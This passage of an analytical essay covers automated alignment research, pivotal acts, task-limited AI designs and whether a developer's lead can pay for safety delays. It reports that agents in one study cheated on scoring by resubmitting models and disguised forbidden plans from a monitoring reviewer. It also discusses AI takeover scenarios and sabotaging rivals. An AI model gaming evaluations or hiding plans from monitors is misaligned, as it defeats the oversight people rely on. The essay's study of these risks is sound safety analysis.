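In August 2026, researchers at or associated with Anthropic published evidence that AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents worked on small open models with about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

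For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. The rules forbade using test data or copying good behaviour from a stronger model.

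Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

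According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For each of the ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

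Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The humans contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's most striking comparison is between that method, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the average of six human proposals, which closed 20%. The agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for humans to refine, not as a direct contest.

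The price of the work fits Leike's argument well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher received $150 an hour. Excluding the processors used for training, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. With a 1,000% tax, an agent would cost $44 an hour, still less than a human. At 100 times the original price, it would cost about $400 an hour, more than a human, but it would still work faster.

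A smaller study tested whether a model could align one more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was aligning (156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests). The 65% also came from the same auditing tool whose score Sonnet 5 was working to improve.

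A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by submitting the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself.

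The main limitation is that researchers already knew how to measure all ten behaviours. Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed humans at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but this too was a well-specified problem. Much of alignment research is harder to score. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers who relied on such work would go ahead with false confidence, unlike developers who had found no solution and knew it.

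Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty, especially for conceptual research, where people often have to rely mostly on their own judgement of an argument. He hopes that automated researchers can first do a lot of experimental work on better ways to check the rest of the research. The August experiment makes that first stage more plausible. It gives less reason to be confident about speed, because the agents could try hundreds of ideas only by limiting each training run to half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. If so, safety could improve more slowly than capability.

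### Succeeding too small or too late

Carlsmith concedes that a developer could solve the alignment problem in his sense and still not prevent a disaster. Another developer's rogue system might already have escaped. The successful developer might have too little power compared with its reckless rivals, or its method might be too expensive for it to keep up in an ongoing race. He leaves stabilising the world out of his definition partly to concentrate on the technical problem, and partly because some ways of doing it, such as extensive top-down control, also frighten him.

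A method that is competitive enough when it first works can be inadequate a year later. Carlsmith's best answer to the danger of being too late is to start sooner, using systems that can already improve safety but are well short of superintelligence. Starting sooner gives the systems' work more time to take effect, and a developer with a lead might use that lead to gain more time. This doesn't help against a rogue system that is already too powerful to stop.

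A small developer is at a greater disadvantage when the alignment tax is high. Suppose a careful developer owns 5% of the world's AI computing power and faces a 1,000% tax on everything its systems do. Its systems accomplish only as much as unsafe ones would with about 0.5%. That may be enough to find a better training method, but it is very unlikely to be enough to defend the world against systems running on the other 95%.

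A small developer can still publish what it learns, and a good method or a convincing demonstration of danger is equally useful whoever produces it. But rivals will adopt the method only if they can bear its alignment tax in the products they sell, and Leike thinks 10% may be too much for those products. If a safe system is far too expensive for the market, it would have to influence other developers by discovering a method cheap enough for them to use, or by producing evidence strong enough to make them accept the cost.

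## The case for one decisive use of a limited system

A safe AI system that is too expensive to compete in the market could still protect the world if its owners used it once to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI system. Suppose it costs a hundred times as much to run as an unsafe system. Almost nobody would buy it for everyday work, but if the unsafe system could do that one job for $1 million, the safe one could do it for $100 million, which a large company or a government can afford. If the job succeeded, the owners would never have to compete on price.

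Yudkowsky calls such a job a pivotal act, which he defines as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years from now, either by settling the outcome in humanity's favour or by making a good outcome far more likely. Most of the acts he and his colleagues discuss would do this by stopping everyone else from building a catastrophic system.

He keeps the term narrow because people can connect almost any work to the survival of humanity. He compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces in it, where a red ace is a superintelligent AI that turns out well and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing but not pivotal.

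A system can be safe and very clever but useless for this purpose. For example, an AI might be confined to proving theorems people have chosen in advance, while a separate program checks each proof and then discards it. This AI could hardly hurt anyone, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky would, however, consider a system useful if it copied fifty researchers' minds onto computers and ran them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each researcher would do about 27 years of thinking per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer have to hurry because of rivals working at ordinary speed.

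### Why a bounded task might be easier to align

Yudkowsky had in mind a task-limited system for such a job. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as an AI that carries out short-term goals its users give it. He contrasted it with a "Sovereign", which makes its own long-term plans and acts on them without waiting for orders.

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his early alignment work, explains why the limited system might be easier to build safely. Its users can more easily describe what they want. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is difficult, but probably less difficult than telling it everything that humans value. The system can also stop and ask its users questions before or during the task, if it notices that something is unclear.

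A task-limited system can also have limited abilities. It needs only enough ability for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Once the task is done, the task-limited system gains nothing by gathering more resources and carrying on.

This last advantage is hard to secure. Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to paint cars pink. If the AI gets a higher score for every additional pink car, or for being slightly more certain that the cars are pink, it always has a reason to do more. Its designers need it to paint one car, avoid side effects and then stop. Nobody had a reliable way to build that into a powerful AI, and Arbital treats it as an open research problem. The article claims only that a bounded task might make alignment "insanely difficult" instead of "impossibly difficult".

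In the comments below the article, Christiano objected that a system that keeps asking people for instructions would be at an incredible disadvantage. People would have to be involved in every medium-term or long-term decision, and a single decision may require help from other AI systems, which in turn require human decisions. If each decision leads to three smaller ones that also need a person's answer, one initial decision becomes a total of 121 after four further levels and 1,093 after six. The demand for human attention can therefore grow much faster than the size of the project.

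Christiano would have the system predict most of the answers and consult a person only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI might then search for a proposal that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious system that reports the large effects it expects and lets people check them.

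Christiano's objection matters most for systems that have to run a company or a government day after day. A developer could assign a thousand people to supervise a single job. But a job large enough to stop every rival in the world may involve a huge number of decisions, some of them urgent, and then the objection would apply again.

### Why a weak system would not be enough

In 2022 Yudkowsky presented the pivotal act as something humanity needs but doesn't know how to achieve. He argues that a system that is merely harmless, like a sponge, isn't enough because other developers could still build a dangerous one. The act has to stop all of them, he says, including those who don't want to be stopped. His usual example is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of processor used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would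 require.

He then argues that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning no act that is strong enough to stop everyone else but needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If people could stop every other developer by their own efforts, they could do it now and wouldn't need AI.
2. They can't, because the other developers are about as capable as they are and would resist.
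3. The AI must therefore be able to do things that its owners couldn't have worked out how to do themselves.
4. An AI with such abilities could also do great harm, so its weakness can't be what makes it safe.

The owners can't simply give the AI the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky points out that a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he expects that whatever lets an AI solve one very hard problem will help it solve others. He compares running such a system to running a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only because its design keeps working.

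Training makes this harder. Developers can let an AI fail thousands of times at small, safe tasks and correct it after each failure, but they can't train it this way to shut down every rival, because the rivals would notice and a serious failure might kill everyone. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training tasks to a dangerous job on the first attempt.

Yudkowsky says he would accept a system that could carry out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard.

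The weakest step in the argument is from the fact that people haven't managed to do something to the conclusion that they couldn't work out how to do it. People often fail to stop something dangerous because they lack time, labour or agreement rather than a brilliant idea. Many modest AI systems could provide a lot of labour, and evidence from experiments with AI could produce agreement that doesn't exist today. Yudkowsky answers that better public debate won't stop a developer who ignores it. His argument is therefore much stronger against a plan for one developer to overcome all the others by itself than against a plan in which governments help.

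### How much competitiveness the plan still needs

A pivotal act makes some forms of the alignment tax almost irrelevant. High running costs don't matter much if the owners use the system only briefly, and the system doesn't have to be useful to ordinary customers. But it still has to be powerful enough to carry out the act, and ready before someone else builds a catastrophic system.

Suppose a developer could build an unaligned system capable of the act today, and its nearest rival will be able to do so after a lead of L months. If alignment takes a further a months and the act itself takes w months, the plan can work only if:

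a + w < L

The developer has time for four months of alignment work and a one-month operation if its lead is six months, but not if its lead is three. Yudkowsky has suggested that others might become able to destroy the world anywhere from three months to two years after the first developer could. The same method could therefore be adequate with a two-year lead and useless with a three-month one, even if its running costs were zero.

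Rivals also make the decisive act harder. If many organisations have AI systems only slightly weaker than the front-runner's, they can use those systems to defend themselves. The aligned system must then be better at attacking than all the others are at defending, at least for this one task. An alignment method that severely reduces an AI's abilities could make that impossible. The plan therefore removes the need to compete in every market, but it may still require the aligned system to perform extremely well at this task.

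Supporters of pivotal acts add that the world might still need one even if alignment were competitive. If attacking is much easier than defending, a single misaligned system might kill everyone even though the aligned systems are just as capable. Christiano thinks the world could handle this danger as it tries to handle terrorism, by strengthening its defences against particular technologies and restricting access to them through laws and treaties. These measures would have to keep working for as long as dangerous systems were possible, but no single measure would have to solve the whole problem.

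### Two narrow designs

Two of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview show what people might gain from an AI that does much less than a general-purpose agent.

In a proposal called microscope AI, developers train a model to make predictions about a dataset but don't let it act in the world. They use transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a neural network, to find out what the model has learned. People use that knowledge to make better decisions. The developers also use the tools to check that the model is only predicting and isn't pursuing an aim of its own.

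This would be a poor way to control a robot or make thousands of routine decisions, because a person has to be involved each time. It could work much better for running a company or planning AI research, where a few good decisions matter a great deal and a person's time is a small part of the cost. Hubinger thought training such a model was likely to be competitive, but didn't know how expensive extracting the knowledge would be.

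Microscope AI can't stop a rival by itself. Its owners might learn how to build a safe agent, or find evidence that convinces other developers to be careful, but people would have to act on what they found. Knowledge powerful enough to end the race between developers could also be dangerous if others obtained it.

It is also unclear whether a model can know so much without doing something like planning. To answer "What is the best thing for this person to do?", a model apparently has to search for good actions. Developers would have to rule out such questions or find a safe way for the model to answer them, and they would need tools that could detect planning before the model learned to hide it. If they succeeded, they would have a partial answer to Yudkowsky, since the model would be safe because it had no aims rather than because it was weak.

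The second proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. Having very little information about people should make it much harder for the model to deceive them. But it might still create other models that reason about the excluded subjects.

STEM AI could do more than microscope AI to keep its owners ahead of rivals. Hubinger suggests that using it to make advances in fields such as protein folding or nanotechnology might make them rich and powerful enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. They could then spend heavily on aligning a more general system without worrying that someone would overtake them.

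However, a model that knows nothing about humans can't help align AI systems with human wishes, and this is the only one of Hubinger's proposals with that limitation. If the model's discoveries made advanced AI easier to build, rivals might build unsafe systems sooner with no added progress in alignment research, leaving the world in more danger than before.

One way round this would be to give STEM AI a task that helps alignment indirectly, such as developing technology to copy human minds onto computers. That would bring it close to Yudkowsky's example of the fifty researchers. Arbital describes a similar task-limited system, which understands the physical world deeply but avoids modelling human minds in detail. Yet the owners would need to know that the copied researchers were sane and accurate, and it is hard to see how a system could check this without understanding minds. Hubinger is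 unsure how much such projects could help.

Neither design overcomes Yudkowsky's argument. Microscope AI leaves the decisive action to people, who may not be able to carry it out. STEM AI might produce a technology powerful enough to be decisive, but an AI that can invent such a technology is no longer weak enough to be safe for that reason alone.

### Who would carry out the act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that any single act strong enough to save the world is also very dangerous. He therefore thinks no single organisation should plan one.

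He argues that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intended to disable its competitors by force would frighten them, giving them more reason to hurry and take risks so that they could act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers might reasonably wonder whether those people would one day use the company's AI against them. If the company did get a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

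Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act has a gap. Even if someone will eventually build a catastrophic system if the world lets every AI project continue, the first company to build a safe system doesn't necessarily have to stop the others itself. As its AI improves, the company can show influential people outside the industry abilities they had thought impossible, and those people can then help introduce regulation.

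Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the work among many states and companies. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if different institutions designed the devices, approved them and installed them in their own jurisdictions. He considers the process safer, because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier, because nobody would have to fear a sudden takeover, though he doesn't claim that it will succeed.

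Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He argued that someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and that Critch hadn't said what would happen to a country that refused. Yudkowsky said he talks about destroying GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

This is a fair criticism of the immune system, which would almost certainly need some way to compel people who didn't cooperate. But the police also use force, and most people don't equate them with a private army. Even if the equipment is the same, others' response is affected by which institution uses the force and whether anyone can hold it to account. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to do it.

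Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended pivotal acts in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration prevent the catastrophe, but as there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to whoever can do it. The institute has since turned to campaigning for an international treaty.

Soares agrees that it would be wrong for this small group to decide how everyone should live. He thinks the group should prevent anyone from destroying the world, then leave the question of what kind of future to build to a process that allows people's moral views to improve. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to fix their values permanently, and he sees no reason to think that any modern society deserves that power either.

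His argument gives the group a good aim but no way to make them stick to it. Arbital lists temptation as the obvious disadvantage of a task-limited system, because the system will do whatever its users ask while they have it. Soares hopes that anyone careful and competent enough to align the system would also be willing to give up the power it brings. That may be true, but people who are very good at a difficult technical job are not always willing to give up power, and nobody outside the group could make them.

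In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that a company strong enough to stop every other country from using powerful computers would also be strong enough to impose almost anything else on them. He thinks governments would be right to regard such a company as a threat to their existence, and he expects them to respond much more effectively than Yudkowsky assumes. He admits that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual political success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

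Christiano considers the search for a single pivotal act misguided. Like Carlsmith, he expects many smaller contributions from aligned AI to add up. Besides helping with research and evidence, aligned systems could take up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow explosively.

A participant in the online discussion *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* similarly complained that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Another participant answered that AI will destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. That may be true, but many people could carry out a major action together over several years.

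How fast AI improves probably matters more here than any argument about the term. Yudkowsky expects that one system could quickly become far more capable than everything else. In that case, defences built up gradually could suddenly fail, and whoever has the first such system may get only one chance to prevent the next. Christiano expects AI to help with research a little at first and then more and more. By the time a system could overpower humanity with extraordinary new technology, somewhat weaker systems would already have transformed research and defence, or caused a disaster by more ordinary means. On that view, aligned systems have to stay reasonably competitive throughout, because the world's safety depends on their cumulative contribution.

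### Whether the act would buy enough time

A group that uses a pivotal act only to stop its rivals still has to work out what to build next. Supporters of such an act usually assume that the group will have plenty of time to do this. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* challenges this assumption with a scenario in which nearly everything else goes well.

In this scenario, a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that copies their minds onto computers and removes every outside threat. It keeps them calm and sane, and gives them unlimited time to think before they can launch a Sovereign by majority vote. But the most recent enhancement has changed the values of the quarter of the group who received it. If the others find out, they can vote to take away that quarter's say. The affected members, who are also the cleverest,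 therefore have good reason to persuade everyone to launch a Sovereign soon, using an existing design that nobody has studied closely enough.

Ordinary politics could have the same effect. Suppose a referendum needs a two-thirds majority to launch a Sovereign, and 70% of voters support one design. If their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will lose the power to launch it in the fourth year. They may launch a design that might have a serious flaw, because waiting would mean letting people with different values decide.

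Such flaws can be hard to spot. One well-known proposal would have had a Sovereign act on the combined wishes of humanity, with a sort of parliament to settle disagreements. The proposal would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for many years.

Soares's plan is especially vulnerable to this problem because he wants the people who carry out the act to hand the most important decision to others. Any group that expects to lose influence in the handover has a reason to make the decision before it happens. A fifty-year ban on launching a Sovereign would help only if no faction could repeal it, and the limited system would have to enforce the ban against its own users.

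## The case that a lead can pay for safety

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can spend extra time on safety and still finish first, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a safeguard that developers can add only after the rest of the system works, and that takes another six months. A front-runner with a year's lead has time to stop and add it. In a close race, a less careful team might overtake one that stopped.

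A lead can also let a developer use a safe system that performs worse than an unsafe one. Suppose the safe system runs a hundred times slower. Until a rival builds the unsafe one, the slow system only has to be better than older systems. Like Carlsmith, Bostrom thinks a front-runner might have to accept a large performance penalty only briefly. It could use the time to organise enough international cooperation to stop anyone from launching the unsafe version.

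A developer can use each month of its lead only once. If it uses four months of a six-month lead on safety, it starts work on its next model only two months ahead, unless it has gained ground in the meantime. Hubinger asks whether a team could train with a given method without losing a reasonable lead, which is in effect asking whether the team has enough months to spare.

### Decisive strategic advantage

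In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the largest possible lead, a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group, gives his definition of the term as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage could accept almost any alignment tax, because nobody could compete with it. It could also carry out a pivotal act.

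The leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argues that a lead of this size could still be decisive if AI improved faster and faster, since a project that started just behind the leader might be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence. A simple formula shows why. If capability doubles every d months and two projects follow the same path L months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

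ratio = 2^(L/d)

With a four-month lead, the leader's system is about 1.26 times as capable as its closest rival's if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Christiano contributed an opposing view to Grace's notes. He argues that new technologies usually spread because an invention is more useful on a larger scale and its owners do better by selling or leasing it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the formula above, a four-month lead would produce that increase only if capability doubled about every nine days.

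A reader replied that the team would only have to overpower particular institutions, such as armies, not outproduce the whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo describes a similar objection, that coalitions would form to counterbalance any front-runner.

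A developer can take extra time for safety without dominating the world, as long as its lead is longer than the delay.

### How long the delay might be

In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed a minimum. He imagined two projects with the same ideas about how to build powerful AI and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but remains careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes T months, then:

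minimum delay = the smaller of T/2 and 24 months

The delay is at least six months for a 12-month project and at least two years for a project of four years or more.

Yudkowsky supports this with examples from engineering and surgery. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, so they check and test them far more beforehand. For some projects, NASA has used repeated reviews and several levels of approval to produce almost error-free software, at about a hundred times the normal cost per line. Surgeons work more slowly on people than they would on equally complicated plants if they could let a tenth of the plants die.

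He also points out that some Roman bridges have lasted two thousand years, far longer than their builders needed. It takes a deep understanding of bridges to build one that only just stays up. Similarly, developers who don't fully understand their AI can't know which part will fail, so they have to take costly precautions with every part.

Some of these precautions would slow the system. If people have to approve every major action, it can't work faster than they can. Others would slow its builders, who might have to inspect each new component, build a second AI to check the first, or stop and investigate whenever something strange happened. Yudkowsky expects at least one important idea to take 500% more work than a careless project would need. He thinks people who expect a short delay are making the usual mistake of planning as though nothing will go wrong.

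The claim assumes that alignment isn't trivial. It also assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can be highly intelligent while having almost any goal. If greater intelligence automatically brought good aims, or if the right aims were very easy to specify, the careful project would have little extra work to do. The delay would also be shorter if developers could do most of the alignment work alongside the rest of development, or if the reckless project had to do much of the same work to get a usable product.

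The engineering examples make a substantial delay plausible, but they don't establish the figure of 50%. Some concern money rather than time, and a developer can often pay for more reviewers without finishing much later. AI systems that help with alignment research could also shorten the delay. But a chance of success just above 25% is a very low standard, and a developer who wanted to be 90% sure would presumably need longer.

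### Plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2025 that people should prepare different plans, labelled A to D, for different amounts of political will and time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, uses the same letters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its Plan A, the United States and China slow AI development together, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, leaving ten years for safety work.

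The other plans assume less cooperation. According to a summary by the website Timewell, Plan B is to sabotage China's AI development, Plan C is to use some of the lead for safety, and Plan D is to race at full speed. There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes Plan B more broadly as fighting China with an American-led coalition.

In Plan C, a single company uses its own lead to work on safety. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, worked out a rough version of this plan, which a reader summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They assume that a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead and that its managers would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In Plan D, the safety team may have no way to stop its own company from training more capable systems.

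Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company save most of its lead for later. It would keep developing AI until its systems were capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, then pause to make those systems trustworthy. They favor waiting because safety researchers will get more done per month with better AI to help them. If AI tripled the speed of safety research, a six-month pause would produce 18 months' worth of work at today's speed. A tenfold speedup would raise that to five years' worth.

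The company shouldn't use its whole lead during the pause, because its AI systems will need some time to build their successors safely. Waiting to pause is also risky, since the company could lose control of its systems before it reaches the stopping point. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk in exchange for a more productive pause. They would stop earlier if the company had a longer lead, and might do so if the company doubted that its safeguards would hold.

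Bostrom reaches a similar view through a different argument, which considers only what is best for people who already exist. He finds that under many assumptions, developers should move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A pause doesn't stop the rivals, who will eventually build systems as powerful as the front-runner's. Greenblatt and Larsen see four ways to prevent a disaster after that:

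- The front-runner gives its rivals an alignment method cheap enough for them to use.
- It stays ahead of them permanently.
- Governments force them to stop or to use the method.
- The front-runner sabotages them.

If the alignment tax is still high after the pause, rivals who are racing hard won't use the method, and they could overtake the front-runner if it does. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of Plan C.

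People who agree on the length of a lead can still disagree about how much it would help. Some think a reasonable, good-faith effort with a few extra years would probably succeed. Others think most researchers don't yet understand the hard parts of alignment, in which case six more months would change very little.

More time isn't always better either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons why even an agreed delay can't last indefinitely. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have, and improved chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. Kokotajlo had earlier suggested hoping for a moderately close race. A very close race leaves no time for alignment, but when nobody is in a hurry, unaligned designs have time to win through small advantages in price and performance.

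### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. An earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which the recent gap was eight points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A developer improving at OpenAI's pace would therefore need about eight months to close the gap, twice the four-month estimate.

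The companies at the front are closer to one another. The median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's index is about seven weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score for two weeks before Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it, and OpenAI regained first place with GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. The scores differed by only about a point each time, much less than the margin of error. A company's lead can also last longer than one model's time at the top, because the company can replace that model with a better one of its own.

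Comparisons with Chinese models give a rough idea of the American lead over China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), covers only cybersecurity and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

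For a 12-month project, these gaps would pay for the following delays:

| Measure | Gap | Share of a 12-month project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top | about 7 weeks | 13% | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | 28% | yaroslavvb |
| Average open-weight lag | 4 months | 33% | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.6 behind Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months | 42% | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 50–58% | Epoch AI |

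Only the cybersecurity gap is large enough to cover Yudkowsky's six months, and it would leave the front-runner almost no time to spare. The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It cautions that some private testers may have used poorly run copies of the open models, which would exaggerate the difference.

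All these estimates depend on when companies release their models, which can be long after they build them. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, so a comparison of release dates would have put OpenAI almost four months further behind than it was. These delays distort the estimated gaps between companies only if some companies wait longer than others. A company that spends months on safety tests will look slower than one that releases its models immediately. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

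Nobody outside the companies can therefore say with much confidence how long the front-runner could pause without losing its lead. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two American companies are each one month behind the leader. If that were true, the leader could extend a 12-month project by only about 8% before they caught up.

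### Losing the lead, or not spending it

A rival might erase the lead by stealing the model. Training a frontier model takes a lot of time and computing power, but a thief can copy the finished model as a file. If the front-runner then pauses for four months to align its model, the rival has four months to use and improve the unaligned copy.

Bostrom suggested that even a project that monitored the leader closely would need months to change its approach. One reader of Grace's notes asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These difficulties would slow someone who stole research code much more than someone who stole a finished model and had enough computing power to run it.

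Greenblatt and Larsen point out that theft can also make it easier to slow down without losing a lead. Suppose American companies are cooperating but have poor security, and China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models. If the Americans slow down, there is less to steal, so China slows down too. The Americans therefore lose very little of their lead by slowing to the speed China could manage by itself. This works only while China depends on stolen models and every American company keeps cooperating.

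The other danger is that a developer with a long lead might refuse to use it for safety. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to behave much less reasonably than their plan recommends. They think it might be right for a company to stop making its models more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and devote everything to safety research it can share with them. But they think chief executives would be very unlikely to agree.

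A government could decide to use a lead for safety instead of leaving the decision to a company. Plan C would also apply if the United States used its lead over China to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without falling behind. How a larger lead affects a developer's caution is a question for theoretical models of AI races, but a lead at least gives a responsible developer a choice it would not have if its rivals were level with it.

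### The cost of getting ahead

Trying to gain a lead can leave everyone with less time. Suppose a careful company and its rival are both 24 months away from building dangerous AI. The careful company raises more money and cuts its time to 18 months, which gives it a six-month lead if the rival doesn't react. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, neither has a lead, and the world has six fewer months to work on alignment.

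Many people concerned about AI risk therefore object to starting new AI companies, even careful ones. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* includes successful but careful AI projects among four ways to reduce the risk, but acknowledges that much of its audience assumes they do more harm than good. The objection is weaker if rivals are already going as fast as they can, because a new company can't make them speed up. Information security, another of the four, can protect a lead without making anyone hurry. Kokotajlo's main argument for delay applies regardless of who is ahead. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it creates.

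A long lead also concentrates power. Bostrom notes that closer competition makes it less likely that one small group will determine the future. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, in which several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. The time for safety would come from an agreement rather than from one company's advantage.

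The conflict between safety and shared power is less severe when AI improves slowly. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the front-runner's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is a useful advantage but not enough to dominate the world. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. The front-runner could then have both enough time to align its systems and enough power to ignore everyone else.

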